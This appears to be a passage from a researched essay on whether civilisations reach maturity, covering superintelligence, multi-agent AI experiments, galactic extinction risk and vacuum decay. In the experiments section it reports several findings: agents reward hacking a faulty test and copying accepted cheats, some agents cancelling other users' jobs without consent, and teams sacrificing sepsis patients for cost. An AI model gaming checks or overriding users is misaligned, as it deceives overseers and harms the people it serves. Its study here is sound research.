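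People would not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster just because technology developed ten times faster. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The paper compares the situation to a century in which technology develops at its actual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Leaders would have less time to understand each new development before they had to respond. Institutions would struggle too, since new treaties can take years to negotiate and terms of office normally last years.

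But the mismatch might not last. Discoveries should eventually become scarcer, and a civilisation that got through the fast decade could spend the next thousand years improving its institutions. The argument supports a lasting failure of maturity only if some of the hurried decisions are hard to reverse. The paper gives reasons to think some would be. For instance, if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, however unfair the original division was.

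### Whether superintelligence would bring wisdom

The argument from speed depends on human judgement staying roughly as it is while technology advances rapidly. But a superintelligence that could do a century of chemistry in a decade might also do a century of moral philosophy and institutional design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the fastest progress in subjects that depend on reasoning or simulation rather than slow experiments. Much of philosophy depends on reasoning alone, so understanding of ethics might advance faster than weapons engineering.

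The practical benefits could be large. AI advisers could predict the effects of a policy before a government tried it, and AI brokers could find agreements that human negotiators would miss. People would not have to follow all of the reasoning, because an AI with a record of thousands of accurate forecasts would have earned some trust on questions that nobody could easily check. Greater wealth should help too, as richer societies have tended to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars. The paper lists many dangers, but its view is that AI will probably improve human reasoning on balance.

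Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can go further. Adam Ford, one such realist, expects advanced minds to converge on moral truth. Sufficiently good reasoners might arrive at the same ethics, just as mathematicians who work independently arrive at the same theorems. If they also acted on what they discovered, capability and maturity would tend to arrive together, because a civilisation that started with poor values would improve them as it became more intelligent.

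Bostrom has a reply that is compatible with moral realism. Even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an AI might be very good at planning but lack whatever faculty that comprehension requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will occur on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, including at moving all his suffering to Tuesdays.

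The realist can still argue that if moral understanding requires only the general reasoning that makes an AI good at science, highly intelligent agents with terrible goals may be rare, even though Bostrom can describe them. Nobody knows whether moral understanding requires anything more. A civilisation also needs the people or AIs who hold power to act on the moral truths that some of its minds discover.

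Advice has the same limitation. Officials can already consult impartial experts, but according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. They might reject a superintelligence's advice because they disliked it, or because constant exposure to persuasive AI had made them distrust any clever argument. That distrust would be reasonable, since an official who can't follow an argument can't tell whether it is misleading.

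Groups of AIs may not use expertise well either. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that AI teams were better at identifying their expert than at using what the expert knew. They tended to average expert and non-expert opinions, especially in larger teams. But seeking consensus also made the teams more robust to hostile members, so deferring to whoever seems cleverest could weaken that protection.

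An obedient AI raises a different problem, because it will serve its owner's aims whether or not they are wise. If a small group used moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, nobody could ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control that too. Developers could instead build AI that refuses to help with a power grab, which seems worth doing, but somebody has to choose what it will refuse. An AI that overrode its owner on moral grounds more generally would be safe only if its moral judgement were already good. A moral realist might answer that such an AI would learn what is right, but whether it tried to would depend on the goals it started with.

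Aligned superintelligence would therefore make maturity much easier to reach for a civilisation that already wanted it. This is a good reason to doubt that nearly every civilisation would fail, even if few are wise at the start. Superintelligence would help least where those in charge did not want to be corrected.

### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Researchers can already observe capable AIs failing to cooperate. Four studies from October and November 2026 looked at groups of AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor or calendar.

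*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran on the same Anthropic model. In the team, one agent managed the project and gave each of the other eight a part of the software to write. One task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both targets, and the agents had to decide how far to favour lives over money.

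Teams often favoured money much more than single agents did, but using a more capable model did not consistently make a team better or worse. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17 points.

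Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was harming patients and try to fix it. Controlling for those three behaviours removed 84% of the single agent's advantage. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help in either task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

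Those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, which more closely resembles a society with divided interests. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. When sharing the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. A single agent acting for all the users achieved 64%.

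Larger teams did worse, partly because many of their members never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can do well in total while treating some members badly.

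*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how misconduct spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to get past the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could also see their teammates' submissions.

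| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The marks mattered because agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission. But many agents also copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected, perhaps because the cheat still showed them code that would pass. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked much better if it came before the system accepted the earlier cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat carried no mark, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted.

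These figures can't be assumed to be typical of AI in general, because about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, including all those in the table, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Cheating in the networks also depended on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

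Groups can also fail without anyone misbehaving. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests between shared services. In two of the models tested, groups did better when each agent had a different number in its instructions than when all nine had the same number, although the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases. An AI civilisation of near-identical copies might have this problem, because its members would tend to make the same choice at the same time.

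In all these experiments, agents that could do the work individually did it badly together, and the remedies were familiar from human organisations. But this tells us little about superintelligence, because many of the failures had mundane causes that a much more capable system could probably find and fix. In one set of scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues had agents place group orders and bookings in which one user had made a special request. Another agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it often did not reach that agent's working context in time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block.

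The experiments also leave out much of what maturity involves. The researchers set the goals, so the agents did not have to decide which goals were worth pursuing, and no group had to deal with another civilisation. In *Worse Together*, a single coordinator did better than most of the teams, so a superintelligence might avoid the difficulties of teamwork by acting as one. That would be harder once its parts were in different star systems and messages between them took years.

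## How risk adds up across many independent settlements

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, argues that settling other star systems would increase the risk of extinction in the long run. People often recommend such settlement as insurance, because a disaster on one planet would leave the others intact. But each new settlement is also another place where someone could start a disaster that spreads to all the rest, and people who live light years apart are hard to govern. Stone concludes that a civilisation spread across the Galaxy would almost inevitably destroy itself unless it had an extremely effective system for preventing this.

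### Local disasters and disasters that spread

Stone sorts disasters by how far they reach. Nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and runaway greenhouse warming are limited to one planet, so a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere would survive them. Others, such as a supernova, a rogue planet that disrupts other planets' orbits, or an attack with high-powered lasers, could destroy a whole star system or several neighbouring ones. The largest in this group, a quasar at the centre of the Galaxy, could sterilise much of the inner galaxy. All of these have a limited range, so a civilisation that kept expanding would eventually be too large for any one of them to destroy.

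A galactic existential risk is an event that could destroy a civilisation's prospects however many star systems it occupies. Most of Stone's examples spread by themselves. Hostile von Neumann probes could multiply from one system to the next. Strange matter, which is hypothetical, might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, would spread at nearly light speed and destroy everything it reached.

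In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a simple model of the trade-off. Each century, every planet has a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys civilisation there and a one in a million chance of starting one that destroys it everywhere. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so local disasters end the civilisation only if they strike every planet in the same century.

| Number of planets | Chance per century that local disasters strike them all | Chance per century of a disaster that spreads |
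|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 63% |

With these figures, the civilisation is safest with six planets. Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, but if there is any chance of a disaster that spreads, then past some number of planets, each new one adds more danger than protection.

Ord doubted that population affects risk in the same way as the number of independent star systems. A well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizen, so doubling its population need not double the danger. But doubling the number of independent systems might double it if nobody can restrain the most reckless system.

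### Stone's guesses

For each galactic existential risk, Stone guessed, without a model, how likely it is to be possible and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation once it started. For most of the risks from speculative physics, Stone entered 10% to represent uncertainty, and noted that a conservative figure would be more like 1%.

| Risk | Stone's guess that it is possible | Stone's guess that it would end a galactic civilisation |
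|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% |
| Contact with another universe | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

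Stone thought it extremely likely that at least one risk on the list was both real and capable of ending a galactic civilisation. If the risks are independent, the guesses imply a 99.6% chance. But that figure depends heavily on self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens, which are dangerous on this scale only if attackers can overcome prepared defenders. Without those three risks it falls to 74%, and without vacuum decay as well it falls to 48%. Much of that 48% comes from the 10% placeholders.

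The list of galactic risks is probably incomplete. Stone listed 100 threats from space that could destroy Earth and counted the number discovered in each decade to see whether discoveries were slowing down. The rate seemed to have passed its peak, but Stone still assumed that the list of galactic risks contained less than half of those that exist. Stone has since become less confident, and now puts the chance that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

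### How small chances accumulate

Suppose there are N settlements, and each has a chance p of starting a disaster that spreads in any given year. The chance that none of them does so over t years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself Nt times. When p is small, this is very close to

S(t) ≈ e^(−Npt)

where S(t) is the chance that no such disaster has started by time t.

For example, suppose a civilisation has 100 million settlements (N = 10⁸), each with a one in a trillion chance per year (p = 10⁻¹²) of starting a disaster. A single settlement would go about a trillion years, on average, before starting one, which is roughly seventy times the age of the universe. But the chance that at least one of the settlements starts a disaster is about 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand, each year. The chance that a disaster has occurred reaches 50% after about 6,900 years. After 100,000 years, the chance that the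 civilisation has avoided one is about 0.005%.

The calculation assumes that all the settlements exist from the start, but settling the Galaxy would take tens of thousands of years even at close to light speed. If the number of settlements grew with the square of time and reached 100 million after 100,000 years, the chance of a disaster starting before then would still be 96%. A civilisation that failed in this way would probably have settled thousands of systems first, so this is a filter only in the loose sense unless those settlements were hard to see. The formula also gives the chance that a disaster has started, which is not quite the chance that everyone is dead, because even vacuum decay would take tens of thousands of years to cross the Galaxy.

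### Whether the risk keeps falling

Stone argues that anything with a chance above zero in each period will almost certainly happen eventually. That is true if the chance stays the same, but it need not be true if the chance keeps falling. Suppose that each settlement's yearly chance of starting a disaster halves every 1,000 years. With 100 million settlements, the expected number of disasters over all future time is

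10⁻⁴ × 1,000 / ln 2 ≈ 0.14

and the chance that none ever happens is e^(−0.14), or about 87%. The table compares this with three other patterns, all of which start from the same combined risk of 10⁻⁴ a year.

| How the risk changes | No disaster after 10,000 years | After 100,000 years | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| Falls to a half after 1,000 years, a third after 2,000, a quarter after 3,000 and so on | 79% | 63% | 25% |
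| Halves every 1,000 years for 10,000 years, then stays the same | 87% | 86% | Practically zero |
| Halves every 1,000 years for ever | 87% | 87% | 87% |

In the third pattern, each settlement's yearly risk levels off at about one in 10¹⁵. That is very low by ordinary standards, but still too high for 100 million settlements to all last a billion years. For that, the risk has to keep falling, and quickly enough for the total to stay small.

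More settlements would add to the risk, but not necessarily enough to cancel a decline this fast. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilisation can settle grows at most with about the cube of time, and repeated halving eventually outpaces that growth.

The risk could fall if physicists prove that some of the disasters are impossible, or if settlements adopt safeguards that improve with experience. But each settlement might also gain access to more energy and more dangerous technology over time, and some people might still want to start a galactic disaster. Stone thinks the most likely reason to do so is to end suffering on a galactic scale, so the risk might depend on how well the settlements treat those who live in them.

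Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, discusses a similar assumption about existential risk in general, the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad argues that people who think the risk is high need this hypothesis to justify treating risk reduction as overwhelmingly important, and that the hypothesis is probably false. If that is right, a fall as steep and lasting as the one in the last row of the table should not be taken for granted.

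The formula also treats p as a known number. A commenter on Stone's essay objected that this makes the settlements look more independent than they are, since the same physics applies to all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no settlement could ever start a disaster that spreads, and a 50% chance that each has a two in a trillion chance per year of starting one. The average risk is still one in a trillion, but the chance of surviving 100,000 years is just over 50% instead of 0.005%. Stone replied that a galactic civilisation would need to know which case it was in, and did not see how it could. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make disaster nearly certain.

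### Attack and defence between star systems

Several of the risks in Stone's table depend on whether war in space is offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is easier than defending. Stone thought it was, but acknowledged that most people Stone had discussed it with disagreed. Countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone could not imagine a defence against a self-replicating probe that studied its target's defences and redesigned itself to overcome them.

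Lukas Finnveden, who replied to the essay at length, puts the chance that space war is offence-dominant at less than 50%. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny region of space. Defenders can make that difficult by moving what they want to protect unpredictably.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge develops this argument using a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, two equally advanced galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Millidge assumes that known physics holds and that both sides have prepared, and considers three kinds of weapon.

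Lasers give no warning, but the attackers would be aiming from observations 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict where a star would be, but not where a habitat would be if it kept changing course at random. Lasers would also be harder to focus than Millidge supposes. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out that a beam from an array thousands of kilometres wide would spread over millions of kilometres on the way. By the standard diffraction formula, hitting a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius with visible light would require an array tens of millions of kilometres across.

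Projectiles can correct their aim as they approach. But at 90% of light speed they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and defenders would only have to blind their sensors and push them slightly off course. The critique objects that this is harder than it sounds, and estimates that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules. But the projectile would carry about 10²⁶ joules of kinetic energy, so the attackers would have used at least a million times as much energy as the defenders.

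An invasion fleet would have to slow down, which would make it easy to detect for thousands of years, and then fight a civilisation with all its industry nearby. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would almost certainly survive, and that attackers would usually use more resources than they could hope to gain. The critique disputes several steps in the argument but concludes that Millidge is probably right.

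Stone's argument, however, is mainly about settlements within one galaxy, where distances are far shorter. A projectile launched at 99% of light speed from ten light years away would arrive only about five weeks after the light from its launch. The essayist Gwern similarly expects that the inhabitants of a solar system would not see incoming vessels until it was too late. A habitat could still dodge a laser fired from ten light years away, because the attackers' aim would be 20 years out of date when the beam arrived. A change in speed of just one metre per second would, over that time, put the habitat about 600,000 kilometres from where they expected it. But a planet could not dodge, so safety from neighbours might require people to live in moving habitats, which would be less efficient.

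Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that military technology already gives attackers the advantage in space. Distance and preparation seem to help defenders more than simply being in space does, and a young settlement might lack both.

Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026, notes that the resources an attack would require might not deter attackers who valued destruction for its own sake. Defenders would also have to catch nearly every self-replicating probe, because any that established themselves could attack from nearby.

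Stone now thinks physics probably favours defence, which makes the rows for machines, superintelligence and aliens less alarming. But vacuum decay does not have to be aimed at anything, and Stone knows of no defence against it.

### Finnveden's other objections

Finnveden doubts that self-replicating machines would end an advanced civilisation. Stone's essay quotes a scenario from the novelist Charlie Stross in which probes destroy civilisations as soon as they show signs of technology. An established civilisation would be a much harder target, because it could watch for machines building weapons and destroy them before they became too powerful. But it would have to watch uninhabited places, and in the example with 100 million settlements, about 999 in every 1,000 of the Galaxy's stars would have none. Stone now thinks such machines would be most dangerous if they could multiply in uninhabited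 space.

Finnveden is quite concerned about something like "societal collapse or loss of value", but does not think it belongs on the list. Unlike vacuum decay, it would not automatically destroy everything everywhere. If one settlement fell apart or became cruel, the others could carry on, so having many settlements would still reduce the risk of losing everything. An ideology or a malicious AI could perhaps spread by radio, but only to settlements that were listening.

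Finnveden also thinks there will be time to find solutions, because interstellar settlement is slow and difficult enough that very capable AI should come first. If people succeed in aligning that AI, it could work out how to settle the Galaxy safely. One commenter suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing anything too dangerous. Another, on the forum LessWrong, argued that a single superintelligent government would already control every settlement. N in the formula would then be closer to one than to 100 million, though a mistake by that government could affect everyone.

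Stone hoped this was right but worried that AI might speed up technology more than wisdom, so that the first mission would leave before anyone had a plan. One mission could start a self-sustaining expansion. Later and faster ships could probably catch up, but the settlers might refuse to be governed by an AI, and the task would be harder if they had already built von Neumann probes.

The forecasts support Finnveden here. Stone cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for the first interstellar mission with humans on board is 2248, whereas many of the AI forecasts described earlier fall within the next few years or decades. An intelligence explosion could make that mission happen much sooner, but superintelligence would already exist by then. It could help plan the mission, though people might not follow its advice.

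They also disagreed about whether a sufficiently advanced civilisation could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Stone argued that it could, so if vacuum decay is possible, someone could eventually trigger it. Finnveden replied that physicists can describe a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could ever make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. A disaster might similarly be possible in principle but need more energy or matter than any settlement could gather.

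### Whether distant settlements could escape

Settlements might also escape a disaster by moving away from it fast enough, but speeds do not simply add in special relativity, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 70% of light speed are moving at about 94% of light speed relative to each other, and a signal from one can still catch the other. The reader was correcting another commenter, who had suggested that two probes leaving in opposite directions at close to light speed would separate at nearly twice the speed of light, so nothing that happened to one could ever reach the other.

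A ship can outrun slower hostile probes, but it can only delay being caught by something that spreads at light speed. Suppose a ship has been travelling at 99% of light speed for 1,000 years when vacuum decay starts at home. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the decay catches it 99,000 years later, as measured from home. If the ship stops to found a settlement, the decay catches it much sooner. The commenters concluded that the survivors would be a thin shell of settlements moving outwards, while the disaster destroyed everything behind them.

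The expansion of the universe would eventually carry some settlements permanently out of reach. One commenter estimated that this would take roughly 20 billion years for the two probes, and another expected our local group of galaxies to be cut off from the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. This separation could save part of a civilisation that had spread far enough before the disaster began, but it would not protect settlements in the same galaxy.

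Stone's argument therefore rests mainly on the assumption that independent settlements will continue to have some chance of starting an unstoppable disaster, and that this chance will not fall towards zero quickly enough. If so, even tiny chances would eventually be fatal. *Destroying the universe* draws a similar conclusion about vacuum decay. If it can be triggered deliberately, any sufficiently advanced civilisation could destroy most of the future's value on its own, so unrestricted space settlement would be unwise. But if no settlement can start such a disaster, p is zero for that risk, and adding settlements does not increase it.

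## Whether one civilisation could trigger vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the clearest candidate for a disaster that no defence could stop, because it would arrive almost as soon as the first sign of it. Forethought points out that punishment after the fact would also be useless. Whether Stone's argument applies to vacuum decay depends on whether our vacuum can decay and whether anyone could trigger it.

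### False and true vacuum

Physicists describe the world in terms of fields that fill all of space, such as the electromagnetic field. Particles are small disturbances in these fields, and the vacuum is what remains when there are no particles. We normally assume the vacuum is the arrangement of the fields with the lowest possible energy, but it might only have less energy than similar arrangements, while a very different arrangement has even less. In that case our vacuum is a "false" vacuum, and the lowest-energy arrangement is the "true" one. Physicists call a false vacuum metastable because it can last a very long time without being permanent.

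Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the present state to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If pushed partway up the side, the boulder rolls back, but there may be a deeper valley on the other side of the hill.

The whole universe would not have to cross the hill at once. *Destroying the universe* compares the process to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Once the bottle is open, the carbon dioxide would have less energy as a gas, but a bubble of gas needs a surface, and making a surface costs energy. A bubble of true vacuum needs a wall for the same reason. In the simplest approximation, which Strumia (2023) reviews in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, a bubble of radius r that is not yet moving has energy

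E(r) = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

where σ is the energy cost of each unit of wall area and ε is the energy released by each unit of volume that decays. The cost grows with the square of the radius and the gain with its cube, so the total rises until r = 2σ/ε and falls after that. A bubble smaller than this critical size shrinks and disappears. A larger one grows, and the energy it releases accelerates the wall to nearly the speed of light.

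Bubbles can also appear by quantum tunnelling, which occasionally lets a system pass through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Such a bubble has to start at one and a half times the critical radius, where the energy released inside it equals the energy needed to form its wall. On current theory this is so rare that we should not expect it anywhere in the observable universe for far longer than the universe has existed. A civilisation that wanted to cause decay would have to supply the energy for a critical bubble itself.

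The best-studied possibility involves the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), if the field moved to a much higher value, particles would become so heavy that gravity would overwhelm the forces holding them apart, and atoms would collapse. A 1980 calculation by the physicists Coleman and De Luccia suggests that the interior of the bubble would also collapse, so nothing else would be likely to evolve there.

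Strumia considers whether someone could hold back a very small bubble by bombarding its whole surface with particles, and even use it as a source of energy. This might be possible in theory, but Strumia warns that control "is not established" and would involve dangerously short times. Only whoever made the bubble would have any chance of stopping it. A civilisation might therefore cause a disaster accidentally while trying to get energy from a bubble.

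### Whether our vacuum is metastable

The Standard Model, the best current theory of particles and every force except gravity, suggests that the Higgs field has a lower-energy state beyond a barrier at around 10¹⁰ GeV. That is nearly a million times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). One GeV is roughly the energy in a proton's mass.

This prediction is very sensitive to the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable only if that mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured value as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV. This is about one standard deviation above the limit, which would make metastability roughly 85% likely if the errors follow a normal distribution. Another method of determining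 the mass gives a value 2.6 standard deviations above the limit, which would make metastability almost certain. *Destroying the universe* puts the probability of metastability at 90%, which seems reasonable.

The 90% chance of metastability assumes that the Standard Model still holds at energies far beyond any experiment. Undiscovered particles that interact with the Higgs field could make the vacuum stable. *Destroying the universe* gives an 80% chance that no such particles do, partly because indirect searches have found little sign of new physics and partly because theories that add it at intermediate energies tend to look contrived. The essay grants that judging theories this way is controversial. Multiplying 90% by 80% gives a 72% chance of metastability, which the essay rounds to 70%.

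Physicists disagree widely about this extrapolation. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) identified 105 researchers with relevant expertise and received 20 replies. Respondents gave a mean probability of 45.6% that our vacuum is metastable, but their answers fell into three groups.

| Probability that our vacuum is metastable | Respondents | Usual reason |
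|---|---|---|
| 70–95% | 7 | The Standard Model predicts it |
| 50% | 6 | Nobody can know what happens at such high energies |
| 0–10% | 7 | The Standard Model probably fails at such high energies |

Most respondents agreed on what the Standard Model predicts but not on whether to believe it. The mean happens to be close to the answer given by those who thought the question couldn't be answered, so it doesn't represent a shared estimate.

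Our vacuum could also be metastable for reasons unrelated to the Higgs field. String theory, a candidate for a quantum theory of gravity, appears to allow a vast number of vacua, nearly all of them metastable. *Destroying the universe* treats some picture like this as probably right even if string theory is wrong, and puts the chance that our vacuum is metastable in this way at 80%. Two of the survey's respondents similarly argued that most systems have several low points, so our vacuum is unlikely to be the lowest. If the two kinds of instability are independent, the essay's figures imply a 94% chance of at least one.

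### Why triggering decay would be hard

Strumia calculates that triggering decay through the Higgs field would take only about 500 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one metre. This would be hard to do because the energy has to take the form of about 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, which overlap and act together in a region far smaller than a proton.

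Colliding two particles would almost never trigger vacuum decay, however energetic they were, because the chance that a few particles turn into a thousand coordinated ones is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴. Colliding a great many particles tends to produce a hot fireball, and heat raises the barrier to decay. Very dense matter would not help, because particles get their mass from the Higgs field, so raising the field makes the matter heavier and takes even more energy.

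A civilisation could instead try to assemble the Higgs bosons. But they decay almost immediately, few collisions produce one, and the rest would fill the region with debris. *Destroying the universe* gives a 10% chance that an advanced civilisation could overcome these problems. Strumia calls the whole discussion speculative and concludes that fundamental physics has a significant built-in safety factor.

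A 2026 update to Strumia's paper casts some doubt on that conclusion. It adds a scheme using sustained electron beams, which trigger decay in a simplified simulation. The beams would need energies millions of times higher than any existing accelerator provides, and the result depends on favourable assumptions, so Strumia says that "a full computation is needed". *Destroying the universe* does not discuss this scheme. If a full computation confirmed the result, the essay's 10% would look too low.

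Tiny black holes might also trigger vacuum decay. Making them would not require such delicate coordination, because gravity collapses any energy packed tightly enough. *Gravity and the stability of the Higgs vacuum* (2015) argues that small black holes could greatly speed up decay, while Strumia and others calculate that decay would remain exponentially slow. *Destroying the universe* gives the sceptics an 80% chance of being right.

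The most direct way to make a suitable black hole is to collide particles at the Planck energy, where the quantum effects of gravity become strong. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* estimates that this would take an accelerator 10,000 light years long with existing technology. Better methods might shorten the accelerator considerably, but the particles would be so small that they would hardly ever hit each other. *Destroying the universe* therefore predicts that the project would need engineering on the scale of a galaxy, and gives a 30% chance that an advanced civilisation could do it.

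### Physicists' views on triggering decay

Stone and colleagues also asked their respondents how likely it was that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 answered 0%, five answered between 90% and 100%, one answered 10%, and one answered 50%.

The published mean of 18.8% is inconsistent with this breakdown. Five answers of at least 90%, together with the 10% and the 50%, would bring the mean of 20 answers to at least 25.5% even if all the others were zero. The published standard deviation of 42 percentage points is also too large for a mean of 18.8%, but would fit a mean of about 27%. Almost nobody gave an answer close to either mean.

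The most common reason for answering 0%, which four respondents gave, was that decay would already have happened if anything could induce it. The early universe was extremely hot, and other natural processes have had 13.7 billion years to trigger decay. This is a good argument that current colliders are safe, because cosmic rays have struck protons on Earth with about 50 times the LHC's collision energy without triggering decay.

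The cosmic-ray argument is much weaker when applied to what an advanced civilisation could do. Strumia estimates that, even on very generous assumptions, fewer than about 10⁷⁰ cosmic-ray collisions have reached energies near the Higgs barrier. If each had a 10⁻⁴³⁴ chance of triggering decay, we should expect about 10⁻³⁶⁴ decays, so our survival is almost no evidence about whether the vacuum is metastable. A thousand cosmic rays have never collided at once at such energies, let alone in the right arrangement. The heat of the early universe is no better a test, because heat raises the barrier and we have direct evidence of that heat only up to energies far below the barrier.

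Three respondents who answered 0% thought that triggering vacuum decay would take too much energy or that quantum field theory ruled it out. Two said that experiments act only locally and could not affect the Higgs vacuum as a whole. That objection looks mistaken, because a local change is enough if it creates a bubble larger than the critical size.

The five who gave high answers all reasoned that a sufficiently motivated civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. They suggested accelerators as wide as the Sun, or artificial black holes. Stone and Finnveden disagreed about this same principle, and Strumia's analysis somewhat supports Finnveden's side. Producing a thousand coordinated Higgs bosons would break no law of physics, but known particle interactions may offer no practical way to do it.

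The people who replied may not be typical of the 105. Some physicists told the researchers that they had declined because journalists might use the results to suggest that colliders are dangerous. If physicists who thought decay could be induced were more worried about this, they would be underrepresented. Stone and colleagues also suspect that some who replied gave lower answers for the same reason, probably without realising it. But physicists who found the idea silly may not have bothered to answer.

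Stone, Wright and Saleh's forum post *Vacuum Decay* adds that scientists in China could not open the online form. When the researchers counted only respondents who had published on vacuum decay and rated their own answers highly, the mean estimate for triggering it rose from 18.8% to 36.3%. This group was so small that one or two answers could account for much of the rise.

### How the estimates combine

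*Destroying the universe* combines its guesses as follows.

| Source of instability | Chance that it exists | Chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay, if so | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs field | 70% | 15% | 11% |
| Quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The 15% covers two methods: the 10% chance of assembling the Higgs bosons, and a 6% chance (20% × 30%) that black holes would work and that someone could make them. The chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − 0.90 × 0.94, or about 15%. The essay rounds the combined 11% for the Higgs field to 10%. The chance that decay is possible through at least one of the two instabilities is then

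1 − 0.90 × 0.84 ≈ 24%

which it rounds to 25%. This assumes that the two are independent. If they are not, the total could be anywhere from 16% to 26%.

Most of that total comes from quantum gravity, where the evidence is thinnest. The essay offers its 20% chance of triggering such a decay only "if forced to guess", and identifies nobody who has studied the question in detail. Multiplying the survey's two published means gives a lower total of about 9%, or about 12% if the second mean was really 27%, though multiplying averages is only a rough guide. Stone's earlier guess of 50% for vacuum decay is close to the survey's mean for metastability, and well above any of these figures for triggering it.

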